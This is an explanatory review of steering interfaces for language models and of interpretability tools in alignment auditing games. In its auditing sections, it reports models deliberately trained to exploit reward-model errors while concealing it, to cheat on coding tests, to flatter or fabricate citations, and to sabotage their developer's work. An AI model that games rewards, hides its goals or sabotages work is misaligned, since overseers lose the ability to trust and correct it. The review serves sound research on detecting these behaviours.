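| Goodfire's preview (September 2024) | Llama 3 8B | The strength of features linked to a reply | Deprecated, according to a notice of February 2026 |
| Neuronpedia's steering page | Several open models | Features, custom vectors, strength and method | Open |

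### A chatbot stuck on one bridge

On 23 May 2024, Anthropic let people talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors clicked a bridge icon on the Claude website and typed as usual. They could not change the feature's strength, which Anthropic had already set. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the chatbot suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

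Anthropic stressed that no hidden instruction told the model to pretend, and called the steering "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This phrase describes where Anthropic intervened, but the effects on the replies were much less contained. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison (2024) asked the model for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, but no pretzels, and one step required a helicopter. The steering had changed the recipe itself rather than just adding a remark about San Francisco to a normal one.

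Another visitor tested whether instructions could overcome the steering. In *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), the user challenged the chatbot to give ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. It lost all three rounds. In the third, the user asked the chatbot where it was, and it described the bridge rising between rocky cliffs. An unsteered chatbot might also lose occasionally, for example by repeating the forbidden name while promising to avoid it. That could explain the second loss, when the chatbot said it was nowhere near San Francisco, but it is unlikely to explain the third.

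The chatbot also failed to explain its own behaviour. When riceissa asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and said its first message had not mentioned the bridge, though that message had begun by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. A person who didn't know about the steering would not have learned about it by asking.

However, every reply carried a notice telling visitors not to expect "reasonable" responses, and Willison called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird". People who come to see a chatbot go wrong will judge it differently from people who need its help with a task, such as finding a recipe.

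### Goodfire's preview

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gave visitors much more to adjust. Its September 2024 preview combined a chat window with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the tool chose which features to show as controls. For each token in a reply, it calculated how much each feature had raised that token's score above the average for all tokens. It then added these contributions over all positions in the text and showed the user the features with the highest totals.

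Users could then turn those features up or down at layer 19. The upper limit was the highest strength Goodfire had seen in the examples it used to label the feature. The lower limit was the negative of that number, which blocked the feature.

Goodfire found that some features changed the replies reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect, and the labels didn't show which would work. Goodfire suspects that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them. Suppressing a behaviour was harder than encouraging it, because several features often responded to the same kind of text. Turning up one of them was usually enough to encourage the behaviour, but stopping it frequently meant turning down more than one. A user who wanted fewer apologies could find an "apology" feature, set it to its minimum, and see no change.

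A language model wrote the labels, and it described many of the most influential features poorly because these often activate on punctuation or formatting tokens. It would label such a feature as being about the punctuation mark when the feature actually held information about the surrounding text. Someone choosing controls by name could easily miss the ones that worked best. Goodfire's *Play with SAEs on Llama 3* quotes an early user who praised how clearly the features were labelled, but this doesn't show whether the controls had the effects their labels described.

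### Personas and a change of mind

In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* described uses that had come up in work with customers since the preview. One was managing personas, such as giving ten groups of customers different levels of brevity and technical detail. Goodfire also combined several features to build its own persona, "Conscious Llama", which discussed consciousness at length. Goodfire said the original model did not do this. The evidence was a screenshot of one reply, and Goodfire did not show how the original model would have responded to a firm instruction to discuss consciousness.

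Goodfire argued that steering could succeed where prompting fell short, partly because a slider allows any strength between "concise" and "not concise". Its chart of reply length at different strengths supports the narrower claim that steering can vary length by degrees. The chart doesn't show whether customers got better replies than they could have got by typing a word limit.

Goodfire followed the preview with Ember, a service that let programmers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. At the launch in December 2024, the company acknowledged that it was difficult to find the right features and strengths in the larger model. It added a mode called Auto Steer that chose both from a short description, so users could still end up typing an instruction, much as they would in a prompt.

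By February 2026, notices on Goodfire's pages said that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API, which let programs use the service. The notices gave no reason. That month, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said in an episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that steering with the company's first API "still fell short" of prompting and of fine-tuning (training the model further). This admission is stronger evidence than the makers' earlier praise, because makers have an incentive to speak well of their own products. However, Deng was describing how well the method worked, which doesn't tell us what visitors to the preview thought.

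Deng also said that Goodfire did not want steering to be useful only for style, but the demonstration in that episode was stylistic. Her colleague Mark Bissell strengthened a feature in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, which made it write in Gen Z slang while it searched a code base for a bug. The model could still use its software tools, so this change did less damage than the bridge feature had done to the pretzel recipe.

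### Millions of features to choose from

Neuronpedia, a free website for interpretability data and tools, still lets visitors steer. Neuronpedia's *Steering* sets out the procedure:

1. The visitor picks a model, then a ready-made preset, a feature found by searching the labels, or a vector of their own.
2. A slider sets the strength of each feature, and negative values remove it.
3. The visitor sends a message, and the ordinary model and the steered model both reply, side by side.
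4. A button saves the conversation and creates a link for sharing it.

The side-by-side display improves on Golden Gate Claude, where people had to remember what Claude normally said. But it doesn't compare steering with prompting, because the ordinary model receives the same message with no request for the feature's effect. If a visitor turns up a "pirate" feature and only the steered reply sounds like a pirate, the steering clearly changed the reply, but typing "talk like a pirate" might have worked as well or better.

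Visitors can also choose among three steering methods, and the same slider setting has a different effect in each. With an activation of (3, 4), a feature direction of (1, 0) and a strength of 2, the default method adds 2 along the direction, giving (5, 4). Another method multiplies the part along the direction by 2, giving (6, 4). The third caps that part at 2, giving (2, 4). A visitor who changes the method without knowing this could weaken a feature they meant to strengthen.

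The number of features is a bigger obstacle. Neuronpedia advertises a search over 50 million features and vectors, though only some belong to models that visitors can steer. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the release of the autoencoders behind Ember, so they remained available after the service ended. But Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* lets visitors browse the larger model's features, not steer with them.

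### From the Golden Gate to the Eiffel Tower

An outside project started from Neuronpedia's page and tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model. The goal was for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower. The project found one feature in layer 15 that clearly responded to the tower, but finding a steering strength that worked was harder, as two prompts illustrate.

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
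|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| A request for business ideas | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the tower |

Neither setting works for both prompts. A user would have to adjust the slider between messages and would learn that it was too high only when the text became incoherent.

The project then tried many strengths and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The best strength was about half the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. On 400 prompts, replies steered at this strength averaged 0.78 for fluency. Without steering, the same model averaged 1.55 when told to always mention the tower.

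The gap was even wider on a combined score, which averaged 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for the instruction. This score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the steered replies scored 0 on at least one rating. Holding the feature at a fixed level and penalising repeated words improved the results, but the written instruction still did better.

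The Eiffel Tower experiment tested one feature in a small Llama model, and no people judged the replies. Anthropic may have found steering easier because Claude 3 Sonnet is larger or because it picked an unusually good feature. Anthropic's published steering strengths ran from 5 to 10 times the highest activation it had observed. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that range would be about 24 to 48, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20. A day with Golden Gate Claude would have given visitors a misleading idea of how easy it is to steer other models.

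### An interface for people who aren't researchers

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a poster at the design-research conference IASDR 2025, addresses the problem of too many options. It describes a simpler interface for laypeople, built on Goodfire's Ember with Llama 3.1 8B. Two phases of user research guided the design. The team then tested ways to represent features, help users develop a sense of what steering does, and help people who don't know where to start on an empty screen.

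The poster's abstract says existing interfaces overwhelm people with choices about what to type and which features to steer. It gives this as the reason for the project, but doesn't say which interfaces people tried or how the team measured the problem. According to the abstract, user testing found that the most valuable use for laypeople was creating personas for particular purposes. It doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, so readers can't tell whether this was a strong preference among many people or a remark by a few.

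The finding about personas matches what Goodfire heard from customers and chose to demonstrate. This agreement is weaker than it appears because the new interface used Goodfire's own features. People may have valued personas because those features were better at changing a chatbot's manner than at anything else.

### What visitors' enthusiasm can't tell us

People who seek out a steering demonstration are probably more curious about AI than most users, and they choose which conversations to publish. Suppose one conversation in 20 is funny, and people share 40% of the funny ones but only 2% of the rest. About half of the shared conversations would then be funny. Someone who knew Golden Gate Claude only from social media could easily overestimate how entertaining or how consistently strange it was.

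Records of every session would solve this problem, but they are rarely public. Neuronpedia saves the results of visitors' steering so that it can reload and share them. Neuronpedia, Anthropic and Goodfire do not appear to have published how many people steered a model, which features they chose or how often they came back. The closest figure comes from an early Neuronpedia game in which players described what neurons respond to. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This is fairly good evidence that volunteers can label neurons, but the players were not steering a model.

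One public steering demonstration that does keep records is an anonymous website that steers open models into simulated states such as pain and fear. The site, described by dingl30 in *The Saw Test*, archives transcripts and lets visitors rate each reply as eloquent, fine or a dud. Replies with at least two more "eloquent" votes than "dud" votes appear on the main page. The votes measure how well the replies read, and the rule means that newcomers see the most striking ones.

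Even complete records wouldn't show what each visitor wanted. Someone who moves a "formal" slider from 10 to 40 and then closes the page may have got the letter they wanted or given up. Visitors also choose different features and ask different questions, so their results aren't comparable. The trial by Mallavarapu and Gu largely avoided both problems by giving everyone the same drafts and sliders.

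### What a demonstration is good for

The published conversations are more useful as examples of how steering can fail. The pretzel recipe suggests that researchers should check whether a steered reply still answers the request, not just whether the intended theme appears. The forbidden-word game suggests testing whether users can override a slider by typing. The Eiffel Tower results are a reason to try each setting on several kinds of request before showing it to participants. One bad reply shows that a failure can happen, but not how common it is.

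Usage records could also show which controls people choose without instructions. Laboratory tasks tend to hide this. If most visitors picked a preset and never opened the search box, designers would have a good reason to focus on presets.

A newer demonstration comes closer to a test because it gives visitors a goal. Neuronpedia and Anthropic built a page that compares an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version whose activations are capped along one direction, which is meant to make harmful and flattering replies less likely. Visitors can try to provoke such replies with their own messages and share the results. If both versions received every message, counting the harmful replies from each would be a fair measure of how well the cap protects the model against attacks its designers hadn't thought of. The same records could show whether visitors got better at finding weaknesses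 with practice.

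## Do interpretability tools help researchers find hidden behaviour?

The faults in the attribution-map experiments were shortcuts that nobody had trained the classifiers to hide. Safety researchers also worry about faults that a chatbot conceals when asked about them. They practise finding these in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and investigators try to discover it. Tools that expose the model's internals should be especially useful here, because the investigators can't trust what the model says about itself.

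### A chatbot with a secret

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors for reward models to make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on fictional documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five too, along with new ones that it read about during a conversation. It had evidently learned a general tendency to exploit any reward model error it read about. The researchers then trained it not to admit this tendency.

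To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of these errors and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that knowledge.

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | SAEs | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
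| 3 | Weights, but only sent it text | Yes | No | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | API only | No | No | 14+ | 70+ | No |

The training data included 4.5 million sequences of general text, and about one in 10,000 contained the fictional documents. Three teams won, all by finding these documents.

A single researcher found Team 1's answer by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and reading through the SAE features that were active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors, and its examples included the fictional documents.

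Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It used SAE features linked to those quirks to find some training examples containing leftover tags from a hidden scratchpad. The team used the tags in prefill attacks, in which the investigator writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. It then put the quirks it had found into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature led it to the documents.

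Team 3 also used prefills, starting replies with a note about what the model should "remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by luck. It had looked up "Carlos Mendoza", a made-up name in a later training example, and the name also appeared in one of the documents.

Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but they identified fewer than 15% of its behaviours and never found the cause.

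### Why the game doesn't show what SAEs added

Every team with the training data succeeded, with or without SAEs. Of these teams, the one without SAEs was faster than one of the two that had them and slower than the other. Team 4 had no SAEs, but it also had no training data, no weights and different kinds of people. The weights probably mattered little, since Team 3 used them only to generate text. The lack of training data is therefore the most likely reason Team 4 failed, though one team's failure could have other causes.

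Team 1's time of 90 minutes also isn't representative of a typical team with SAEs, because Team 1 was formed only after someone had succeeded quickly. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs. On the first morning, one of its members in New York found the documents before most of the team in California was awake. The organisers then put that researcher, and anyone who had seen the answer, in Team 1 and everyone else in Team 2. Team 2's time is biased in the opposite direction, because the split removed the fastest person.

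After the game, the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. This search uses a small separate model and needs no access to the one under investigation. Team 1's SAE may therefore only have matched a sentence about misbehaving AI with other text on the same subject.

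SAEs worked in some cases where the search failed. For example, a recipe with unwanted chocolate is a poor search query because it mostly resembles other recipes. But the features active while the model generated such a recipe included one for reward-model errors. This is better evidence that an SAE can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's replies. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and their SAE had clearer features than the teams' SAEs.

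This follow-up covered eight techniques, including searches of the data, ways of tricking the model into revealing information, and several uses of SAE features. Some simple tricks were effective. When the researchers had the model continue ordinary text about "the assistant", outside the chat format, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information about the errors. Adding random noise to the activations revealed such information less than 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability "can, in principle, provide real value" to audits, but that they would need more blinded experiments to know whether it does in practice.

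### Replacing the investigators with an AI

Experts are scarce, and each can attempt an auditing exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

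The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. It investigated each model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 extra tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. After each one, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
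| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, inputs generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, inputs generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling replies, inputs generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools that did best overall were all "black-box", meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. The five "white-box" tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

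But the best tools also used a second model, which wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent received all the outputs. Without the second model, the same techniques didn't improve on chat alone. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned results only from 50 preset prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. The comparison therefore shows which tools, as built, suited this agent, but not whether activations contain less useful information than replies do. Also, Goodfire built the SAEs for ordinary Llama, so they may have had no feature for a behaviour that the researchers added later.

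The effect of the internals-based tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table gives the tools' average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Copying good replies | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Copying good replies | Less than 1 point |
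| Documents describing it | Good and bad replies | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Good and bad replies | −3.8 points |

These changes nearly cancel out, so the average effect over all 56 models was close to zero, largely because of honesty steering. The other four tools average roughly three points above chat alone. Testing only the first kind of model would have suggested that internals-based tools clearly help, while testing only the last kind would have suggested that they do harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also scores tools by how much they help an AI agent, notes that it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

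### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without an agent, by asking a language model whether the output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check still didn't help the agent.

One reason is that the agent neglected some of the tools. It never had the model continue raw text in two thirds of the investigations where it had that option. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

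The agent could also see a clue and fail to draw the right conclusion. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The SAE displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues made a similar mistake when they saw a suspicious spike in a chart and accepted it.

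In a more successful case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts on one version of the model. With SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance, it asked about policy and succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the bulk black-box tools.

### Turning activations into sentences

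Labels like "AI governance" leave much of the interpretation to the investigator. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to get fuller descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second uses only that text to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², the same error that an SAE minimises, but an NLA has to express the information in words.

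Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs, which describe a model's activations in words, by giving them to an agent investigating the reward-model chatbot from the 2025 game. When the agent had no training data to search, it found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the chatbot to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

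This is the best evidence here for an internals-based tool, because the agent couldn't have found the answer by searching the data. When it could search the general training text, which contained the fictional documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. The researchers had trained these SAEs on generic text, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs helped an agent only if the SAEs had been trained on text that included the fictional documents.

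There are still reasons for some caution about this result. The researchers applied the NLA near the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained on a later layer identified individual quirks but not the motive behind them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs also produce false statements, since training rewards good reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens. The main comparisons were with chat, SAEs and data search, not with the bulk black-box tools that did best in AuditBench.

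### Would people get the same results?

Agents are much worse than people at the 2025 game. All three human teams with the training data won, while the agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* won 13% of the time on its own and 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. This gap alone wouldn't matter much if the same tools helped both, but Anthropic says its results may not fully apply to human auditors because agents sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track during a long investigation.

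The ranking of tools could change in either direction if people used the tools instead of agents. Team 1's researcher read almost 200 features before finding the right one, and a person with that much patience might get more from an SAE than Haiku did. People would also find bulk output harder to use, since a batch of 100 replies at the maximum length of 128 tokens comes to nearly 10,000 words. Agents may need internals less because they can ask many questions quickly. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) cites an earlier test on simulated networks in which a language model did as well with queries alone as with the weights.

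*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared a person and an agent more directly in a small game. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall reports obscured this evidence. The game tested only one expert, so it can't show how people in general would do, but it shows that a person can succeed with evidence that an agent collects and fails to use.

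If companies leave auditing to agents, AuditBench tests tools roughly as they would be used in practice. It is much weaker evidence about whether a tool helps a human researcher.

### What a trial with human auditors would need

A trial could randomly give half its auditors an SAE or NLA and give everyone the same time, data, search tools and prompting techniques. If 50% of auditors would succeed without the tool and 70% with it, the trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight hours each, that is around 1,500 hours of expert work, about 13 times what the four teams spent in 2025.

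This would be more practical if each auditor investigated several models. If 24 people each examined eight models, four with the tool and four without, they would complete 192 audits. The models would need different hidden behaviours, and these would have to be new because AuditBench's list is public. Some of the behaviours should also leave no trace in the training data, or the trial would mostly test how well people search that data.

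The trial should also include models with no hidden behaviour. AuditBench's agent always had a planted behaviour to look for, and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A tool that made auditors suspicious of everything could do well under those rules. In the sabotage game, two of the five models were harmless, and the auditor still found some red flags in them. He put the chance that each was a saboteur at under 50%, compared with over 97% for the three real saboteurs.

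## What must a study compare to show that the internals made the difference?

If auditors who use a sparse autoencoder find more hidden behaviours than auditors who don't, the tool helps, but not necessarily because it shows them the model's activations. A new tool also gives people a different interface, suggestions about where to look and a reason to expect success, and any of these could improve their results. Researchers need comparison groups that separate these explanations.

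### Five comparisons, from lenient to strict

| What the comparison group uses | What it would rule out if the tool's users did better |
|---|---|
| No tool | That practice at the task explains the result |
| A placebo display or control | That expecting help, or having something to look at or move, explains it |
| Ordinary prompting | That people could do as well by typing requests as they already do |
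| Prompting with help | That the tool only reminded people what to ask for |
| The same interface without internals | That the layout, the labels or the type of control explains it |

In a study of heatmaps, participants in the "no tool" condition see only the model's predictions. A study of a steering slider has no equivalent condition, because participants without the slider can still type their request to the model.

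Placebos matter because expectations alone can change people's ratings. *The Placebo Effect of AI in HCI* (2022) describes an experiment in which 255 people solved the same word puzzles. Some wrongly believed that software was adjusting the difficulty to their errors. They expected to do better than people who knew there was no adjustment, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher, but they made no fewer errors. Warning people that a tool may not work doesn't remove the placebo effect, which persisted in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) even when researchers described a sham AI negatively.

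Sliders can be placebos too. In *The illusion of control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The benefit of a fake slider was about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a similar experiment with 762 US adults. Some had a slider that filtered a Twitter feed by popularity, and others had one that only shuffled the posts. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points, partly because only about 30% of people touched their slider. Since placebo effects vary this much, researchers have to measure the effect in each study instead of subtracting a standard amount from their results.

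Hsu and colleagues also tested several explanations for the placebo effect. One group had a shuffled feed and no slider, in case people just enjoyed the shuffled feed. Another had a button that only swapped the first two threads, in case people enjoyed clicking. The study found little support for either explanation. A steering study could include a placebo slider that pushes the activations in a random direction, as strongly as the real slider does. The text would change, so the slider wouldn't look broken, but its label would be false.

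Comparing a tool with ordinary prompting shows whether it improves on what people do now. In a second condition, participants write prompts with help, either from a list of qualities to consider or from a language model that improves their request. If a slider beats ordinary prompting but not prompting with help, its advantage probably came mainly from its label.

The strictest comparison keeps the interface the same and changes only the source of the information it displays. For TalkTuner, a study could keep the gauges but set them with Garg's word counter. Dinu and colleagues' random bars are a weaker version of this comparison because they carried none of the considerable information that a word counter can provide.

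### Taking the slider apart

A trial that compares steering sliders with a chat box changes three things at once. People drag instead of typing, they see suggested dimensions such as "Formality", and the software changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their DimSteer trial does not separate the benefit of the discovered dimensions from the benefit of having sliders. A study with four conditions would separate the three changes.

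| Condition | How people make changes | Suggested dimensions | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Typing | No | Prompt |
| Chat box with suggestions | Typing | Yes | Prompt |
| Prompt sliders | Dragging | Yes | Prompt |
| Activation sliders | Dragging | Yes | Activations |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one way. The key missing condition is the prompt slider, which looks just like an activation slider to the user. When someone drags "Formality" to 5, the slider adds an instruction such as "formality: 5 out of 7" to the prompt and has the model write the text again.

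Suppose people take 5.7 minutes per draft with the chat box, 5.0 with suggestions, 3.4 with prompt sliders and 3.2 with activation sliders. If researchers tested only the chat box and the activation sliders, they would find a saving of 2.5 minutes and might credit it to steering. With all four conditions, they could attribute 0.7 minutes to the suggestions, 1.6 to dragging sliders and 0.2 to the activations. If prompt sliders had taken 4.9 minutes instead, most of the saving would have come from the activations.

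The benefit of steering may also depend on how people control it. An activation can change by any amount, but this is useful only if people can ask for small changes. A fifth condition could test this with a text box that turns typed requests into steering, as Goodfire's Auto Steer did. If steering beats prompting when people steer with sliders but not when they steer by typing, the advantage comes from combining steering with sliders.

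DimSteer uses activations to find the dimensions as well as to change the text, so both types of slider should carry the same labels. Testing the discovery method would require another comparison, in which a language model proposes the labels and the sliders work as before.

The tools being compared also need to respond equally fast, because people could prefer one for its speed rather than its mechanism. In *DynaVis* (2024), people edited charts by typing requests or by using widgets that a language model had generated. Changes made with the widgets appeared immediately, but people had to wait for the model to handle typed requests.

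### Sliders that leave the activations alone

Several systems show that such controls can be built. Malleable Prompting, the technique presented in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Three paragraphs" becomes a counter, for example, and "friendly" becomes a slider. Counters and dropdown menus rewrite the prompt. Sliders work on the model's probabilities for the next token, p, using the formula

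log p(λ) = log p(without the phrase) + λ[log p(with the phrase) − log p(without the phrase)],

where λ is the slider's position, from 0 to 3. The software then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a message can start only with "Hi" or "Dear". The probability of "Hi" is 0.2 when the prompt doesn't contain the word "friendly" and 0.5 when it does. The slider then has the following effect.

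| λ | Probability of "Hi" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

At 1, the slider has the same effect as the ordinary prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates that effect. The method needs the model's output probabilities but doesn't read or change its activations.

In the trial, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts, such as three successive versions of an email, with Malleable Prompting and with a chat window running the same model. Each version had four required qualities, including tone and audience. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text judged that people met, on average, 3.61 of the four with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat (p = .036). The trials of activation sliders lacked a performance measure like this one, with a known goal and independent judges.

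Participants' complaints about typing suggest why widgets might help. One who had asked the chatbot for a shorter text said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%". But the widgets came with other features, including suggested preferences, highlights of what each control had affected, and a map of earlier versions. The researchers also defined the targets by the same kinds of preference that the widgets control. The trial shows that an interface can improve results without using activations, but it doesn't show which part of the interface improved them.

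In a test without users, the same researchers tried a simpler slider that writes its setting into the prompt. A language model rated the resulting texts from 1 to 7. Each step up in the setting raised the rating by an average of 0.32 with the prompt slider and 0.61 with the probability method, where 1 would be ideal. Across the whole scale, the change was about 1.9 points with the prompt slider and 3.7 with the probability method. Comparing activation steering against a prompt slider this weak would make steering look better than it should. Describing each level in words, or giving an example of it, might make the prompt slider stronger.

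*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) presents controls that work entirely through the prompt. Each widget shows a quality, such as tone, and a value that users can edit or choose from suggestions. The text comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose activations outsiders cannot access. In a lab study, 18 people rated the tool higher than a chat interface for supporting creativity, and reported less mental demand and frustration. DimSteer's participants also reported less mental demand and frustration, so lower workload is poor evidence that activations matter.

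### Why prompting is hard to beat

Automated tests show how well steering must perform to beat a good prompt. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards 500 concepts in each of four test settings. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 on the same combined measure as in the Eiffel Tower project.

| Method | Average score |
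|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on example replies | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 |

The steering methods had an advantage because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. A person with a slider would have to find that strength by hand. The prompts weren't tuned this way, but a language model wrote them, so this test is closer to prompting with help than to ordinary prompting.

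The low score for probe weights is relevant to TalkTuner and Steerable Chatbots, which both used such weights as steering vectors. But it doesn't mean that their controls failed, because they steered many layers at once and covered a few broad attributes, while AxBench steered one layer towards often narrow concepts. Wu and colleagues point out that poor automatic labels partly explain the SAE result.

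Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the steering methods' scores rose little or not at all. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but a slider that beats prompting on a small model may not beat it on a larger one.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with prompting. Llama models answered 171 exam questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it matched the style and up to 5 for coherence.

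| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style but made the answers less accurate. When it made the smaller model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. A user study that scored only style would have ranked Auto Steer first.

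However, the prompting in this comparison was weak. On the 70B model, asking for a style raised the style score by only 0.02 over not asking. A firmer request might have matched Auto Steer on style, though perhaps it would also have lowered accuracy.

More recent work has narrowed the gap by making steering imitate prompting. For *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model process the same reply with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, instead calculates the push from the activation h:

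h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z.

The vector z is the steering direction, and α sets the overall strength. Training adjusts w, b and z. In the most faithful version, it does this by making the steered activations match those the prompt produces. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method steers at the first token but not at the second.

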